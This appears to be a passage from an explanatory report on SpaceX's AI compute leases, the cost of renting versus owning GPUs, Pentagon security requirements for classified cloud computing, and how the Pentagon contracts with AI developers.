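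Most leases also include a service guarantee, such as a minimum share of the month in which the machines must be available, and the supplier credits part of the fee if it misses the guarantee. A guarantee of 99 per cent would allow about seven hours of downtime a month. At Anthropic's fee, each lost percentage point is worth $12.5 million, though a credit doesn't help analysts who needed the machines during an outage. Google's delivery deadline is the closest to such a guarantee among the terms SpaceX has disclosed.

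### What the customers have agreed to pay

The last part of a lease is its termination terms, which in SpaceX's leases greatly affect how much money is at stake.

| Customer | Full monthly fee | Last month of the term | Right to leave | Fees over the full term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice | Nearly $45 billion |
| Google | $920 million | June 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026 | About $30.4 billion |
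| Reflection | $150 million | December 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice after the first three months | About $6.3 billion |

News reports tend to use the figures in the last column, as in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), although that article also mentions the 90-day exit. capefearadvisors calculated the most that customers would owe if they left as soon as they could: about $3.8 billion for Anthropic (three months' fees) and $5.5 billion for Google (about six months' fees). The true amounts would be smaller, because some of those months fall in the ramp. By the same reasoning, Reflection would owe at most about $900 million.

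SpaceX's own accounts show a higher figure than the newsletter's estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, when SpaceX signed all three leases, its new cloud agreements carried $14.1 billion in contracted sales, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. That is still less than a fifth of the roughly $80 billion the leases would bring in if every customer stayed to the end. The newsletter's estimate may be lower because of a minimum term that the prospectus leaves out. Elon Musk described the Anthropic deal on X as "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". If he was right, Anthropic had committed itself for about nine months rather than three.

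Musk also said that the short contract term was SpaceX's idea, and that SpaceX might need the capacity back if computing power became very scarce. According to the prospectus, SpaceX can reallocate the capacity to its own projects. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Sridhar Tayur, who teaches operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, on the risk that customers will leave as soon as they find something cheaper. Google may well do so. It called its lease short-term "bridge capacity" to cover unexpected demand for its Gemini Enterprise product, according to crypto.news' *SpaceX lands Google GPU deal as record IPO countdown begins*.

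A federal agency could not simply copy these terms. Government contracts normally let the agency end the deal whenever it chooses, as long as it pays for work already done, but they don't give the supplier the same right. An agency would want SpaceX to give up its own right to end the deal, particularly for military work, and SpaceX would presumably charge for that.

The agency also has less freedom to sign long contracts, because federal law forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated, and most operating money is available for only one year. A three-year lease would probably become one firm year with options to renew, which looks less valuable to a supplier than three years of guaranteed fees. This need not rule out a deal, since SpaceX's commercial customers have not guaranteed three years either.

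### The Pentagon talks and the unnamed customer

On 17 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX might sell the Pentagon billions of dollars' worth of computing capacity. Rooprai, summarising the report for Reuters, wrote that the talks could still fall apart and that Reuters could not verify the report. SpaceX employees had also discussed charging less than neoclouds such as CoreWeave. Neither SpaceX nor the Pentagon immediately commented.

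The size of the deal is hard to judge from "billions of dollars" without knowing how long it would last. Three billion dollars would pay for Anthropic's block for less than two and a half months, but would cover Reflection's for 20 months. Rooprai mentions only running AI models, while eWeek says the department could also train them. Training would make the network between the chips much more important. Rooprai's summary does not name the users. If they included the NSA or combat units, much of the work would be secret, and SpaceX would need facilities approved for it as well as spare chips.

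SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told a Goldman Sachs conference in September that the company had signed another hosting customer, which would pay $1.11 billion a month from 1 December, or about $13.3 billion a year. Johnsen did not name the customer, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026).

The evidence suggests that the customer is not the Pentagon, even though the announcement came two months after the reported talks. A Russian trade site, ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI заполучила загадочного заказчика, который будет приносить ей $13,3 млрд в год* (2026), drawing on Datacenter Dynamics, says that SpaceX described the customer as an AI business. The secrecy is not unusual. SpaceX's second-quarter accounts use only the name "Customer B" for a buyer that supplied 19.5 per cent of its revenue, which The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX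 will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* takes to be Anthropic.

ServerNews also reports that Johnsen put the total for the leasing business at $41.1 billion a year. The fees from Anthropic, Google, Reflection and the unnamed customer come to $3.43 billion a month, or just under $41.2 billion a year. These four leases account for the whole total, so SpaceX can't have been counting a separate large Pentagon lease in September.

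Later reports don't mention a deal either. ServerNews was still describing the Pentagon talks as a rumour. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026), which covered the third-quarter results in October, named only Anthropic and Google as outside lease customers. The talks may have continued quietly or ended.

### The price of a chip-hour

Leases of different sizes are easier to compare once the fee has been divided by the amount of computing it covers. An average month has about 730 hours, so:

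Price per chip-hour = monthly fee ÷ (number of chips × 730)

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for roughly 325,000 GPUs, which is about 237 million chip-hours at $5.27 each. Google pays $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, or about 80 million chip-hours at $11.46 each, more than twice Anthropic's rate.

Much of the difference probably comes from the age of the chips. Wccftech's *SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 over its mish mash of GPUs* says the original Colossus had over 220,000 GPUs in May 2026. About 30,000 were Grace Blackwell GB200s, and the rest were older H100s and H200s. Colossus II had more than 550,000 GPUs, all GB200s or GB300s. If Anthropic took all of the original Colossus, the other 105,000 or so chips it rents must be in Colossus II.

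If Anthropic pays Google's rate for those 105,000 chips, they would cost about $878 million a month. That would leave $372 million for the 220,000 chips in the original Colossus, or about $2.30 per chip-hour, which is a believable price for mostly older hardware. The calculation shows how a single average price can cover two very different products, though SpaceX has not published such a split and the two customers may simply have negotiated different prices.

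A government buyer looking for Grace Blackwell chips should therefore expect a price closer to Google's than to Anthropic's. The previous section estimated that 100,000 people using AI agents would need 20,000 GPUs, which at Google's rate would cost $167 million a month, or about $2 billion a year. A million people using a chatbot would need 2,000 GPUs, costing about $200 million a year. Classified facilities would add to these costs, and SpaceX might not offer a smaller customer the same rate.

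The rate may not last. Sean Cray, a Moody's analyst, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that SpaceX can charge a premium because its customers need computing power immediately and a large data centre takes years to build. ServerNews reports that SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of June, was expected to pass 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and was aiming for about 10 by the end of 2027. If SpaceX and its rivals build nearly that much, rents could fall sharply. But they could also stay high, because demand has so far absorbed all the capacity the industry has built.

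### Renting compared with owning

At Anthropic's fee, the $29.5 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI Arsenal would rent a block of computing power like Anthropic's for about 23.6 months. The $9 billion requested for the spy agencies would last 7.2 months.

The Pentagon would still have its data centres after a lease would have ended, but that alone doesn't make owning the better bargain, because the two purchases differ in other ways. Rent normally includes electricity, repairs and operating staff, which an owner has to pay for separately every year. AI Arsenal would also pay for hardened buildings approved for top-secret intelligence, whereas SpaceX built Colossus for commercial work. Many of Anthropic's chips are older than the ones the Pentagon would buy. A renter also gets computing power within months, while an owner may wait years for the first chip to be switched on.

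It is more useful to ask how long an owner would have to run each chip before the saved rent covered its price:

Months to break even = cost of owning one GPU ÷ (monthly rent − monthly running cost)

The previous section assumed that a GPU costs $100,000, including its share of the building, power supply and network. Google's rent works out at about $8,360 per GPU a month, and Anthropic's at about $3,850. If electricity, staff and repairs cost an owner $500 per GPU a month, the owner breaks even after 13 months at Google's rate and 30 months at Anthropic's. Electricity would account for perhaps $120 of that $500, based on two kilowatts running continuously at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

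SpaceX seems to have paid much less than $100,000 per GPU. The newsletter capefearadvisors puts the AI division's capital spending at $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and describes the total as the cost of about a gigawatt. But the prospectus shows that 0.3 gigawatts were already in place at the end of 2024, so the spending added only about 0.7, at roughly $29 billion per gigawatt. The newsletter estimates that Google's 110,000 GPUs need about a fifth of a gigawatt, which gives around $53,000 per GPU. The estimate is crude because some of the spending went on equipment that was not yet running. The government would struggle to match that cost because it would be building secure facilities, while SpaceX started with the shell of a factory.

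| Assumptions | Break-even at Google's rate | Break-even at Anthropic's average rate |
|---|---|---|
| $53,000 per GPU, SpaceX's apparent cost | 7 months | 16 months |
| $100,000 per GPU | 13 months | 30 months |
| $150,000 per GPU, with an allowance for secure construction | 19 months | 45 months |
| $100,000 per GPU, with market rents falling steadily by 30 per cent a year | 16 months | Never |

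The Google column is the better guide for new chips. The Anthropic column compares the price of a new GPU with an average rent that includes many old ones, so it makes owning look worse than it is. The bottom row still shows what a 90-day exit can be worth to a renter. If rents fall by 30 per cent a year, a renter who can leave can keep moving to the lower price, while an owner has already paid the old one. At Anthropic's rate, the owner's total saving would peak at about $78,000 per GPU after nearly six years, and by then the chips would be badly out of date.

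At 2026 prices, an agency that can keep new chips busy for two years or more should save money by owning them, provided it already has somewhere to put them. Most agencies don't, and one that starts building now may have to wait two or three years. In the meantime, it can rent or go without. Google, which runs some of the largest data centres in the world, rented from SpaceX for much the same reason.

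Owning chips also loses its advantage if they sit idle. Every row of the table assumes that the agency would otherwise have rented the same number of chips for every hour of the month. If an agency needs them only half the time and can rent them by the hour from a cloud company, renting might cost half as much, and the agency would take twice as long to recover the cost of buying. Leasing has the same problem because the fee is fixed. If a cloud company charged $16 per chip-hour, a lease at Google's rate would be cheaper only for an agency that used the chips more than about 72 per cent of the time.

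Secrecy weakens the case for renting. A commercial supplier can offer a 90-day exit because it expects to find another customer quickly or use the chips itself. If only government agencies may use the building, there are few other customers, so the supplier would want a longer commitment or a higher fee. The agency could end up paying for most of the building without owning it.

Congress would normally fund the purchase of a data centre as an investment, while an agency would usually pay for a lease from its operations and maintenance accounts. A lease the size of Anthropic's would use up the Defense Information Systems Agency's whole $12.3 billion operations request in less than ten months. An agency may therefore choose the more expensive option because Congress has funded the account that pays for it.

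Most agencies will have both steady demand and short bursts, and the cheapest option can differ for each. An agency might need 10,000 GPUs all year and another 10,000 for two months of exercises or a crisis. Buying the second 10,000 would cost $1 billion at $100,000 each. Renting them for two months a year at Google's rate would cost $167 million annually, so the rent would take six years to match the purchase price. But Google's and Reflection's leases ran for at least about six months before either side could leave. On those terms, the agency would pay $502 million a year, and the rent would match the purchase price in two years. For short bursts, the agency would do better to pay by the hour under a JWCC task order, if the cloud companies had chips free on the right network when the crisis came.

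## Making commercial data centres fit for classified work

A secret data centre can use the same chips that SpaceX rents to Google, and Colossus II had plenty of them when the classified clouds had none. But an agency can't just run a cable from Colossus to a secret network, because the cable would also link that network to everything else that can reach the chips, including other customers' software, the tools SpaceX's engineers use to run the site, and the public internet. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that companies can't quickly upgrade a commercial site for classified work either.

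The Pentagon publishes much of what it requires of cloud companies. The main set of rules is DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), which covers military data up to the Secret level.

### Impact levels and the top-secret tier

The Pentagon sorts this data into four "impact levels", according to how sensitive it is and how much harm a leak would do. Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist because the department merged them with other levels.

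| Level | Information | Who may share the hardware | Usual connection | Provider's staff with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public data and other unclassified data of low sensitivity | Anyone | The internet | Any nationality |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which the law requires agencies to protect | Mainly government bodies and their contractors, with strong separation by software | The Pentagon's unclassified network, through a guarded gateway | US persons, meaning citizens, nationals and certain residents |
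| 5 | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies and contractors running systems for them | As for level 4 | US persons |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | The same groups, for Secret work only | SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret network, or another approved circuit | US citizens, normally with clearances |

Much of what the NSA and CIA handle is more sensitive than Secret and falls under policies other than DISA's guide. Intelligence about sources and methods is often "sensitive compartmented information", which a person may see only with special permission on top of a clearance. This information has to stay in a type of secure facility called a SCIF.

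Intelligence Community Directive 705 and its technical specifications set the rules for SCIFs. An official approves the construction plans before work begins and inspects the finished space. The room needs strong walls, alarms and controlled entry. It may also need protection against eavesdropping on the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off. A company converting an existing building is at a disadvantage because nobody was checking for hidden devices during its construction.

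### From shared machines to a sealed room

Commercial clouds are cheap partly because customers share machines. Software divides one server into several virtual ones and keeps customers separate, but a flaw in that software could let one customer read another's data. DISA also worries that police with a warrant for a private customer's files could seize a drive that holds military data as well.

At level 4, software separation is enough if it is strong and the provider monitors it. At level 5, the servers must be physically separate from those of private customers. At level 6, the provider must set aside the entire infrastructure in a facility approved for classified material, although Secret projects from different agencies may share machines there.

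The entire infrastructure includes the "management plane", the systems that the provider's engineers use to start machines, install updates and watch for faults. A big cloud company normally runs these centrally for all its data centres. At level 6 it has to build a separate set that works inside the closed environment without using the company's other computers. DISA expects the closed environment to be an exact or close copy of the commercial cloud. Building one is harder than buying a second set of servers, because commercial cloud software tends to rely on dozens of services elsewhere in the company.

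When the equipment is in a Pentagon building, the room must meet the standard for open storage, which allows secret material to be kept outside a safe. A data centre could hardly work otherwise, since its drives hold data around the clock. Liquid cooling makes construction harder, because large pipes must pass through a wall meant to block people and signals.

### People, hardware and encryption keys

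Engineers who can reach a level 6 system need at least a Secret clearance. Those whose mistakes could have government-wide or worldwide effects need the deeper background check used for top-secret clearances. At least five of the provider's people must have passed that deeper check so they can attend higher-level meetings with the government. Cleaners and repair workers need a background check or an escort. The company itself needs a facility clearance, which is a finding that it can be trusted with classified information at a given site. The clearance process also covers its top management.

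The agency also needs to know where the hardware came from, because a spy could alter a server before delivery. DISA's guide provides for a supply chain risk assessment. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019 restricts federal business with companies that use telecommunications equipment from Huawei, ZTE and certain other Chinese firms. These rules don't require chips to be made in America, a requirement that would exclude most advanced GPUs. For machines already in commercial use, the provider would have to establish who assembled and repaired them and who else could have had physical access.

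DISA wants military customers to be able to encrypt their stored data with keys that only the Pentagon controls. Stolen drives would be unreadable without the keys. Customers can also destroy data without the provider's help by destroying the key to it, if they have encrypted small portions of data with separate keys. If a provider wants to manage the keys through its own cloud service, the NSA has to evaluate that service first, which takes at least three months.

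Encryption doesn't remove the need for the other protections. A GPU normally works on readable data, so a question and its answer are exposed in the machine's memory while the model runs.

### Getting approval

A military organisation must sponsor the cloud company's application. An independent assessor accredited under FedRAMP, the government-wide programme for approving cloud services, tests the service and writes a report. At level 6, DISA checks that report jointly with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which also clears the facility. DISA can then issue a provisional authorisation, confirming to military customers that the service is safe enough for data at that level.

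The customer still needs its own approval, called an authority to operate. An Air Force unit might put a badly configured application on a secure cloud, so the unit's security official has to accept the risk of the complete system. Afterwards the provider scans for vulnerabilities every month and is assessed every year. It must also give six months' notice of a change of ownership, which could be difficult in an industry where companies merge as quickly as xAI and SpaceX did.

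A new supplier can't get level 6 authorisation without a cleared facility, and it can't get the facility cleared without a contract that involves classified work. But agencies prefer to give such contracts to companies that already have authorisation. Amazon and Microsoft overcame this problem years ago. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys from commercial technology companies, was still planning a contract to speed up clearances for start-ups.

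### Taking a model inside

Suppose the Pentagon wants a developer's finished model on a Secret network. The model's parameters, also called its weights, must first be copied there. A trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill one terabyte. A fast office connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy that in about 13 minutes, so file size does not cause the delay.

However, there is no ordinary connection for copying the file over. Staff can carry it in on encrypted drives or send it through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. They then calculate a digital fingerprint of the file and check that it matches the developer's. Changing even a single number in the file would change the fingerprint. These methods are common for closed networks, but the developers have not published the exact procedure for each military model.

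The software around the weights is usually more trouble than the weights themselves. A program has to spread the model across many GPUs and manage users' requests, and it may contain hundreds of components written by other people. Security staff have to check them, and a server on a closed network can't download a missing one. The public version of a chatbot may also depend on web search, an outside login service and remote systems that detect abuse. The developer has to rebuild those features inside the closed network or leave them out.

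If the developer offers the model as a finished service on another company's approved cloud, the service can rely on the security checks that the cloud has passed, but DISA still requires a separate authorisation for the service itself. The agency using the model will also want to test it on its own material, because public test scores are a poor guide to how well a model reads intercepted messages. If the model fails on a secret document, the testers can't send the document to the developer's usual engineers. Someone with a clearance has to investigate, or the testers have to invent an unclassified example that causes the same failure.

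Staff must repeat much of this work for each update. The old version normally has to keep running while they test the new one, so the network needs spare chips just when they are scarce. By contrast, a public service can change models overnight and reverse the change the next morning.

OpenAI's experience shows how one delay can follow another. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reported that the company agreed on 27 February 2026 to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted that the models were not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, though OpenAI and Amazon had just announced a partnership for business customers. In May the chip shortage was still keeping the newest versions of ChatGPT off the classified clouds.

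By September some newer versions had arrived. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, said military users of Maven had tried them and much preferred them to Anthropic's models. Michael had an interest in defending the dispute with Anthropic, and he didn't say which versions he meant or how far they trailed the public ones. He also said that roughly six months after the break with Anthropic, about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other developers' models. Evidently, a model on these networks can be replaced within months, at least when the department's leaders insist.

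### What the developer can still observe

When someone uses a public chatbot, the developer's computers receive the question and produce the answer, so the developer can keep records, look for misuse and see which requests make the model fail. On a closed network, those records are secret and stay on that network. Staff at the developer's offices don't see them, and most employees aren't allowed to see them anywhere.

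In some cases, the developer can still see how its model is used. OpenAI's Pentagon deployment is cloud-only, and the company runs its own "safety stack" around the model, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*. The stack includes classifiers, smaller programs that can check requests and answers for prohibited uses. OpenAI says that running and updating them will let it independently verify that the Pentagon respects the agreed limits. It is also sending engineers to work with the department. They would need clearances to work on the secret system, and could learn much from it that they couldn't share with colleagues who lack clearances.

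It is hard to judge how effective this is, because OpenAI has not explained who reads a classifier's alerts, whether a cleared employee can see the request that triggered one, or how quickly a new classifier can be added to the network. Classifiers are also limited to what passes through the model. One may detect a request to rank possible targets, but not whether an officer checked the ranking before ordering a strike.

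Under DISA's rules, the Pentagon owns its data, and a cloud provider may use that data only as the contract allows. The provider owns certain operating records, such as those on billing, capacity and attempted attacks, unless the contract specifies otherwise. These records could show that an agency's GPU use doubled one weekend, but not what the agency asked the AI models.

The contracts might answer some of these questions. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, including a contract for OpenAI's classified deployment, but many of the documents are heavily redacted. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge, told The Intercept that they show company engineers "working in lockstep" with the department. If so, the developers may learn more about military use from their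 cleared engineers than from any monitoring software.

### Three places to run the model

A cloud company can build separate data centres for the government, a newer supplier can work with an experienced contractor, or an agency can put the equipment in its own building.

| | Amazon's government regions | CoreWeave and Leidos | Disconnected equipment on government premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy level | Unclassified, Secret and Top Secret | Planned for SCIF-accredited data centres | Whatever level the room and system have approval for |
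| Capacity | Nearly 1.3 gigawatts planned, in addition to existing sites | Not announced | Limited by the site; the Venado supercomputer has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips |
| Dates | Top Secret since 2014, Secret since 2017; expansion due to break ground in 2026 | Announced on 30 July 2026, with no opening date | Varies by site; Los Alamos inaugurated Venado in 2024 |
| Who keeps it running | Amazon | CoreWeave runs the cloud platform; Leidos handles integration and cyber operations | The agency or a contractor on site |

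Amazon has the longest record of running commercial data centres for classified work. In 2014 it opened what it calls the first commercial cloud cut off from other networks and accredited for classified work. It now has two Top Secret and two Secret regions, each a group of data centres in one area. Its expansion could cost up to $50 billion. The full amount would be about $38 billion per gigawatt, roughly a third more than SpaceX seems to have paid per gigawatt for Colossus. Extra security may explain some of the difference, but so could different equipment.

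At the ratio of chips to power in Google's lease, 1.3 gigawatts would support about 700,000 GPUs, more than twice what the AI Arsenal request might buy. The NSA could use only part of that. Amazon has not said how it will divide the new capacity among the three secrecy levels, and the NSA could not process intercepted messages in Amazon's unclassified government regions. Some of the capacity will go to Amazon's own Trainium chips, and a developer would have to adapt a model written for Nvidia chips to run on them.

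Amazon has meanwhile been trying to attract more classified business. In June, Konkel (2026) reported in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* that Amazon was opening a Secret cloud to private companies and offering intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits. The credits would reduce an agency's bill but would not add chips to the data centres.

Microsoft has a comparable Secret cloud, with three regions more than 500 miles apart so that one disaster is unlikely to stop them all. US citizens with security clearances run it, and it connects directly to SIPRNet, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*.

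CoreWeave and Leidos would give agencies an alternative to the established clouds, but their plan is at a much earlier stage. CoreWeave (2026) expects the service to use the same technology as its commercial AI cloud and to link up with disconnected equipment in the field. Leidos will support the accreditation work, but neither company has named a site or said who owns the accredited data centres. If they still have to build or convert a data centre, they could face most of the delays that Amazon does.

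Putting the machines on government premises avoids some of the paperwork. The Pentagon can sign a contract for equipment in its own building before the cloud service is authorised, as long as the approval comes before anyone relies on the service. The building may also already have a room cleared for classified work. DISA also allows for a shipping container of commercial cloud equipment to be parked beside a military data centre and connected to its network. An earlier approval of the company's commercial service helps the assessors but does not cover the copy installed on government premises.

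This equipment can keep working when its outside connection fails, which suits a ship or a remote base. But the agency has to carry in every update by hand, and it can't draw on extra chips when demand rises.

A developer gives up the most control when the government runs its models on government machines. OpenAI's classified agreement rules out edge devices, meaning equipment in the field, partly because they could be used in autonomous weapons. But OpenAI does let the government run its models on government machines in some settings, as with o3 on Venado.

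### What Colossus could and could not take

Colossus would be best suited to the least sensitive government work. A military laboratory could train a model there on public data if the rental service had the necessary FedRAMP approval, which is uncertain. The laboratory could then move the weights to a Secret network and train the model a little further on classified documents. Moving unclassified material onto a Secret network is routine, though moving anything exposed to secret data off it is difficult. A site without clearance could therefore do most of the computing for a model used in secret work.

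For level 4 data, SpaceX would have to keep foreign staff away from the systems involved and prove that its software separates customers properly. For level 5, it would have to give federal customers their own servers, separate from those Anthropic and Google use. Both levels would require a controlled connection to the Pentagon's unclassified network.

Secret-level work would probably require closing off a hall at Colossus. The 20,000 GPUs in the earlier estimate for 100,000 users of AI agents would fill about 278 of Nvidia's 72-GPU cabinets and draw around 33 megawatts, or about 3 per cent of the gigawatt that SpaceX claims for the whole complex. The Pentagon would therefore not need to take over the entire site. But the hall would need its own network, management systems and cleared staff, along with an approved circuit to SIPRNet. If a cabinet failed, engineers could no longer move its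 job to a spare one on the commercial side.

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) can treat equipment in a private data centre as "virtually on-premises", as though it were on a military site, if it serves only government users and is in a locked space with cameras, alarms and recorded entry. DISA warns that classified systems may need further protection. Top-secret intelligence would require a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), and bringing a hall inside a converted factory up to that standard might cost more than constructing a new building.

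SpaceX has some advantages over a newcomer. It launches national security satellites, so it must already have cleared employees and facilities, though their clearances would not cover a data centre in Memphis. *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) reported that the Pentagon agreed in May to let SpaceX's AI systems into its classified networks, but that deal doesn't make Colossus fit to receive classified data.

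DISA's guide excludes customers who use dedicated hardware without a cloud service, which might include those leasing bare machines. If so, the Pentagon would have to approve the site through its ordinary process for military computer systems. The reports of SpaceX's talks with the department don't specify the secrecy level of the work, and SpaceX has not said whether any part of Colossus is cleared. Its planned orbital data centres would raise another difficulty, since DISA requires providers to keep military data in the United States or on Pentagon premises unless an official authorises an exception.

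### The risk of using unclassified systems

An analyst who can't get a current model on the secret network may be tempted to use one outside it. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could produce as much as four hours on GenAI.mil, which at the time offered no way to connect its models to other software or build agents. Nothing in the account suggests that the official took classified work home, but a difference that large will lead other people to look for ways around the rules.

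Analysts can safely do some work with public AI models. For example, they can have a model translate a foreign newspaper, or write a search program and test it on invented messages, then take the result to the secret network. But if one user asks about a port's tides, its cranes and the draught of a particular ship in one afternoon, the questions may together show that an agency is following a shipment, even though each is harmless on its own.

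If classified text gets out, DISA calls it a data spill. An agency that controls the encryption keys on its cloud can destroy the key for the affected files and clear any readable copies from memory. If the text was entered into a commercial chatbot, it may already be in logs and backups encrypted with the company's keys. The agency then has to consider whether to ask the company for help, because doing so would show the company's staff which of millions of conversations contains a secret.

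## How AI development contracts work

On GenAI.mil, the official who got more done with Claude on a home computer lacked connections to other software as well as a better model. A language model is of little use to a supply office or an intelligence unit until someone links it to the unit's data, adapts it to the unit's tasks and tests it on them. The Pentagon pays AI developers to do this work. It used a type of contract called an other transaction agreement for the best-known of these deals, the July 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

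### Other transaction agreements

Other transaction agreements are so named because they are not ordinary contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. Ordinary contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a rulebook with standard clauses on costs, audits and termination. Other transaction agreements are exempt from the FAR, so a government official and the company negotiate the terms without starting from those clauses. Congress first allowed the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to use these agreements for research in 1989. It later extended them to the whole department, and to prototypes and production, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office.

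The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* defines "prototype" broadly. A prototype can be a proof of concept, a business process or a new military use of a commercial product. Adapting a developer's existing model to plan supply convoys easily qualifies.

The project must also meet one of four conditions:

- A "nontraditional" defence contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes a significant part.
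- All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- A senior procurement official finds that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

Even large companies can meet the first condition, because a company counts as nontraditional if it has not recently held a defence contract subject to the full federal cost accounting standards. GAO lists Microsoft as nontraditional, although the Pentagon committed $1.7 billion to it through these agreements between fiscal 2021 and 2024. OpenAI seems to have qualified in the same way. The federal record of its agreement, republished as HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, lists significant nontraditional participation and no outside funding.

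Larger projects need approval from more senior officials. For one expected to cost between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must state in writing that the agreement is essential to the prototype's success. Above $500 million, the department must also give the congressional defence committees 30 days' notice. A single $800 million agreement would have required this notice, but four agreements worth up to $200 million each did not. The CDAO had an obvious reason to sign four, since it wanted to work with four developers.

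### Speed, competition and disclosure

The Pentagon committed more than $18 billion through other transaction agreements in fiscal 2024, ten times as much as in fiscal 2016. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them the default for programmes on the department's software acquisition track. The next month President Trump ordered the department to prefer them more generally. The main differences from ordinary contracts are these:

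| | Ordinary contract | Other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wait between solicitation and proposals | Three to six months, by one official's estimate | One to two months |
| Talks with bidders | Restricted during a competition | Officials can share draft wording and revise it with the company |
| Information on the company's costs | Often detailed, and in a standard format | Whatever the agreement requires |
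| Who can end the deal early | Normally only the government | Sometimes either side |
| Production after a successful prototype | Normally a separate award under the usual competition rules | Possible without a new competition |

The time saved varies widely. Officials told GAO that awards for the weapon projects it studied took from about one month to 16 months. The Pentagon's guide calls it a myth that these agreements are always faster, because negotiating every clause can take longer than accepting standard ones.

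The law requires competition "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves officials some discretion. HigherGov's record lists OpenAI's agreement as competed but gives the number of bidders as "not applicable", so it doesn't show whether any developer lost. DefenseScoop reported that the CDAO did not fully answer questions about whether and how it had vetted the models before the awards. A company that loses a competition for an ordinary contract can protest to GAO, but GAO has a much narrower role in disputes over other transaction agreements.

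Outsiders also learn less about the deals, because federal law exempts certain information, such as companies' proposals and confidential business plans, from freedom-of-information requests for five years. Agreements that provide for more than $5 million in payments must normally let GAO examine the company's records, though there are exceptions and the department can waive the requirement.

The Pentagon has trouble tracking what happens to its prototypes. For fiscal 2023, it reported 48 ordinary production contracts that followed from prototypes, but GAO found that only seven fit that description. Most of the others were further other transaction agreements that officials had miscategorized. The department therefore can't say how often prototype spending leads to something the armed forces use.

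### From a prototype to a production contract

Suppose the CDAO holds a competition and chooses two companies to build an AI agent that schedules aircraft repairs. It signs a "fixed amount" agreement, the type it used in July 2025, with each company. The government usually then pays a set sum for each milestone, whatever the company's costs. The milestones might be a design, a demonstration on invented maintenance records and a three-month trial with one squadron.

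The law lets the department give a company a production contract without inviting anyone else to bid if the department used competitive procedures to choose the companies for the prototype and decides that the company completed the prototype successfully. It can do so even if the original solicitation never mentioned a production contract. For an award above $100 million, a senior official must find that using this authority is essential to critical national security objectives, and must notify the defence committees at the time instead of 30 days ahead.

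This makes the first competition far more important than the size of the prototype contract suggests, because the law does not limit how much larger the production contract may be. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for an augmented-reality headset. After the headset had technical problems, the Army cut back the programme and planned a new competition. By April 2025 the Army had committed about $1.4 billion.

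GAO found that ten of the 18 weapon projects it studied had moved or planned to move to ordinary contracts after the prototype stage, often because officials wanted more protection against overpaying. One official who had managed a production agreement thought the government would have got a better deal under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs ordinary contracts. But officials also told GAO that commercial products carry less risk than complex new weapons and are better suited to production agreements. By that reasoning, AI software is more likely than a missile to stay outside the FAR through both prototype and production.

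Public records list the frontier AI agreements as competed, so if the department accepts a prototype from OpenAI, Google or xAI as successful, it could buy the finished system from that developer without a new competition. It could not do this with a developer that did not receive one of the 2025 awards.

### How much of the $800 million the Pentagon committed

OpenAI received its agreement in June 2025, and the Pentagon announced the other three on 14 July. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists each of those three with a value of $200 million, of which $1,999,998 was obligated at the time of award. OpenAI's notice has the same figures. The Pentagon had thus initially committed just under $8 million across the four agreements, or 1 per cent of their combined $800 million ceiling. At an assumed cost of $400,000 a year per engineer, each company's share would pay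 for about five engineers for one year.

The notice names AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company, instead of xAI. Its agreement has the same terms and the next number in the series. The CDAO announced four awards, and the other three match its list, so xAI almost certainly took the contract through AIQ Phase.

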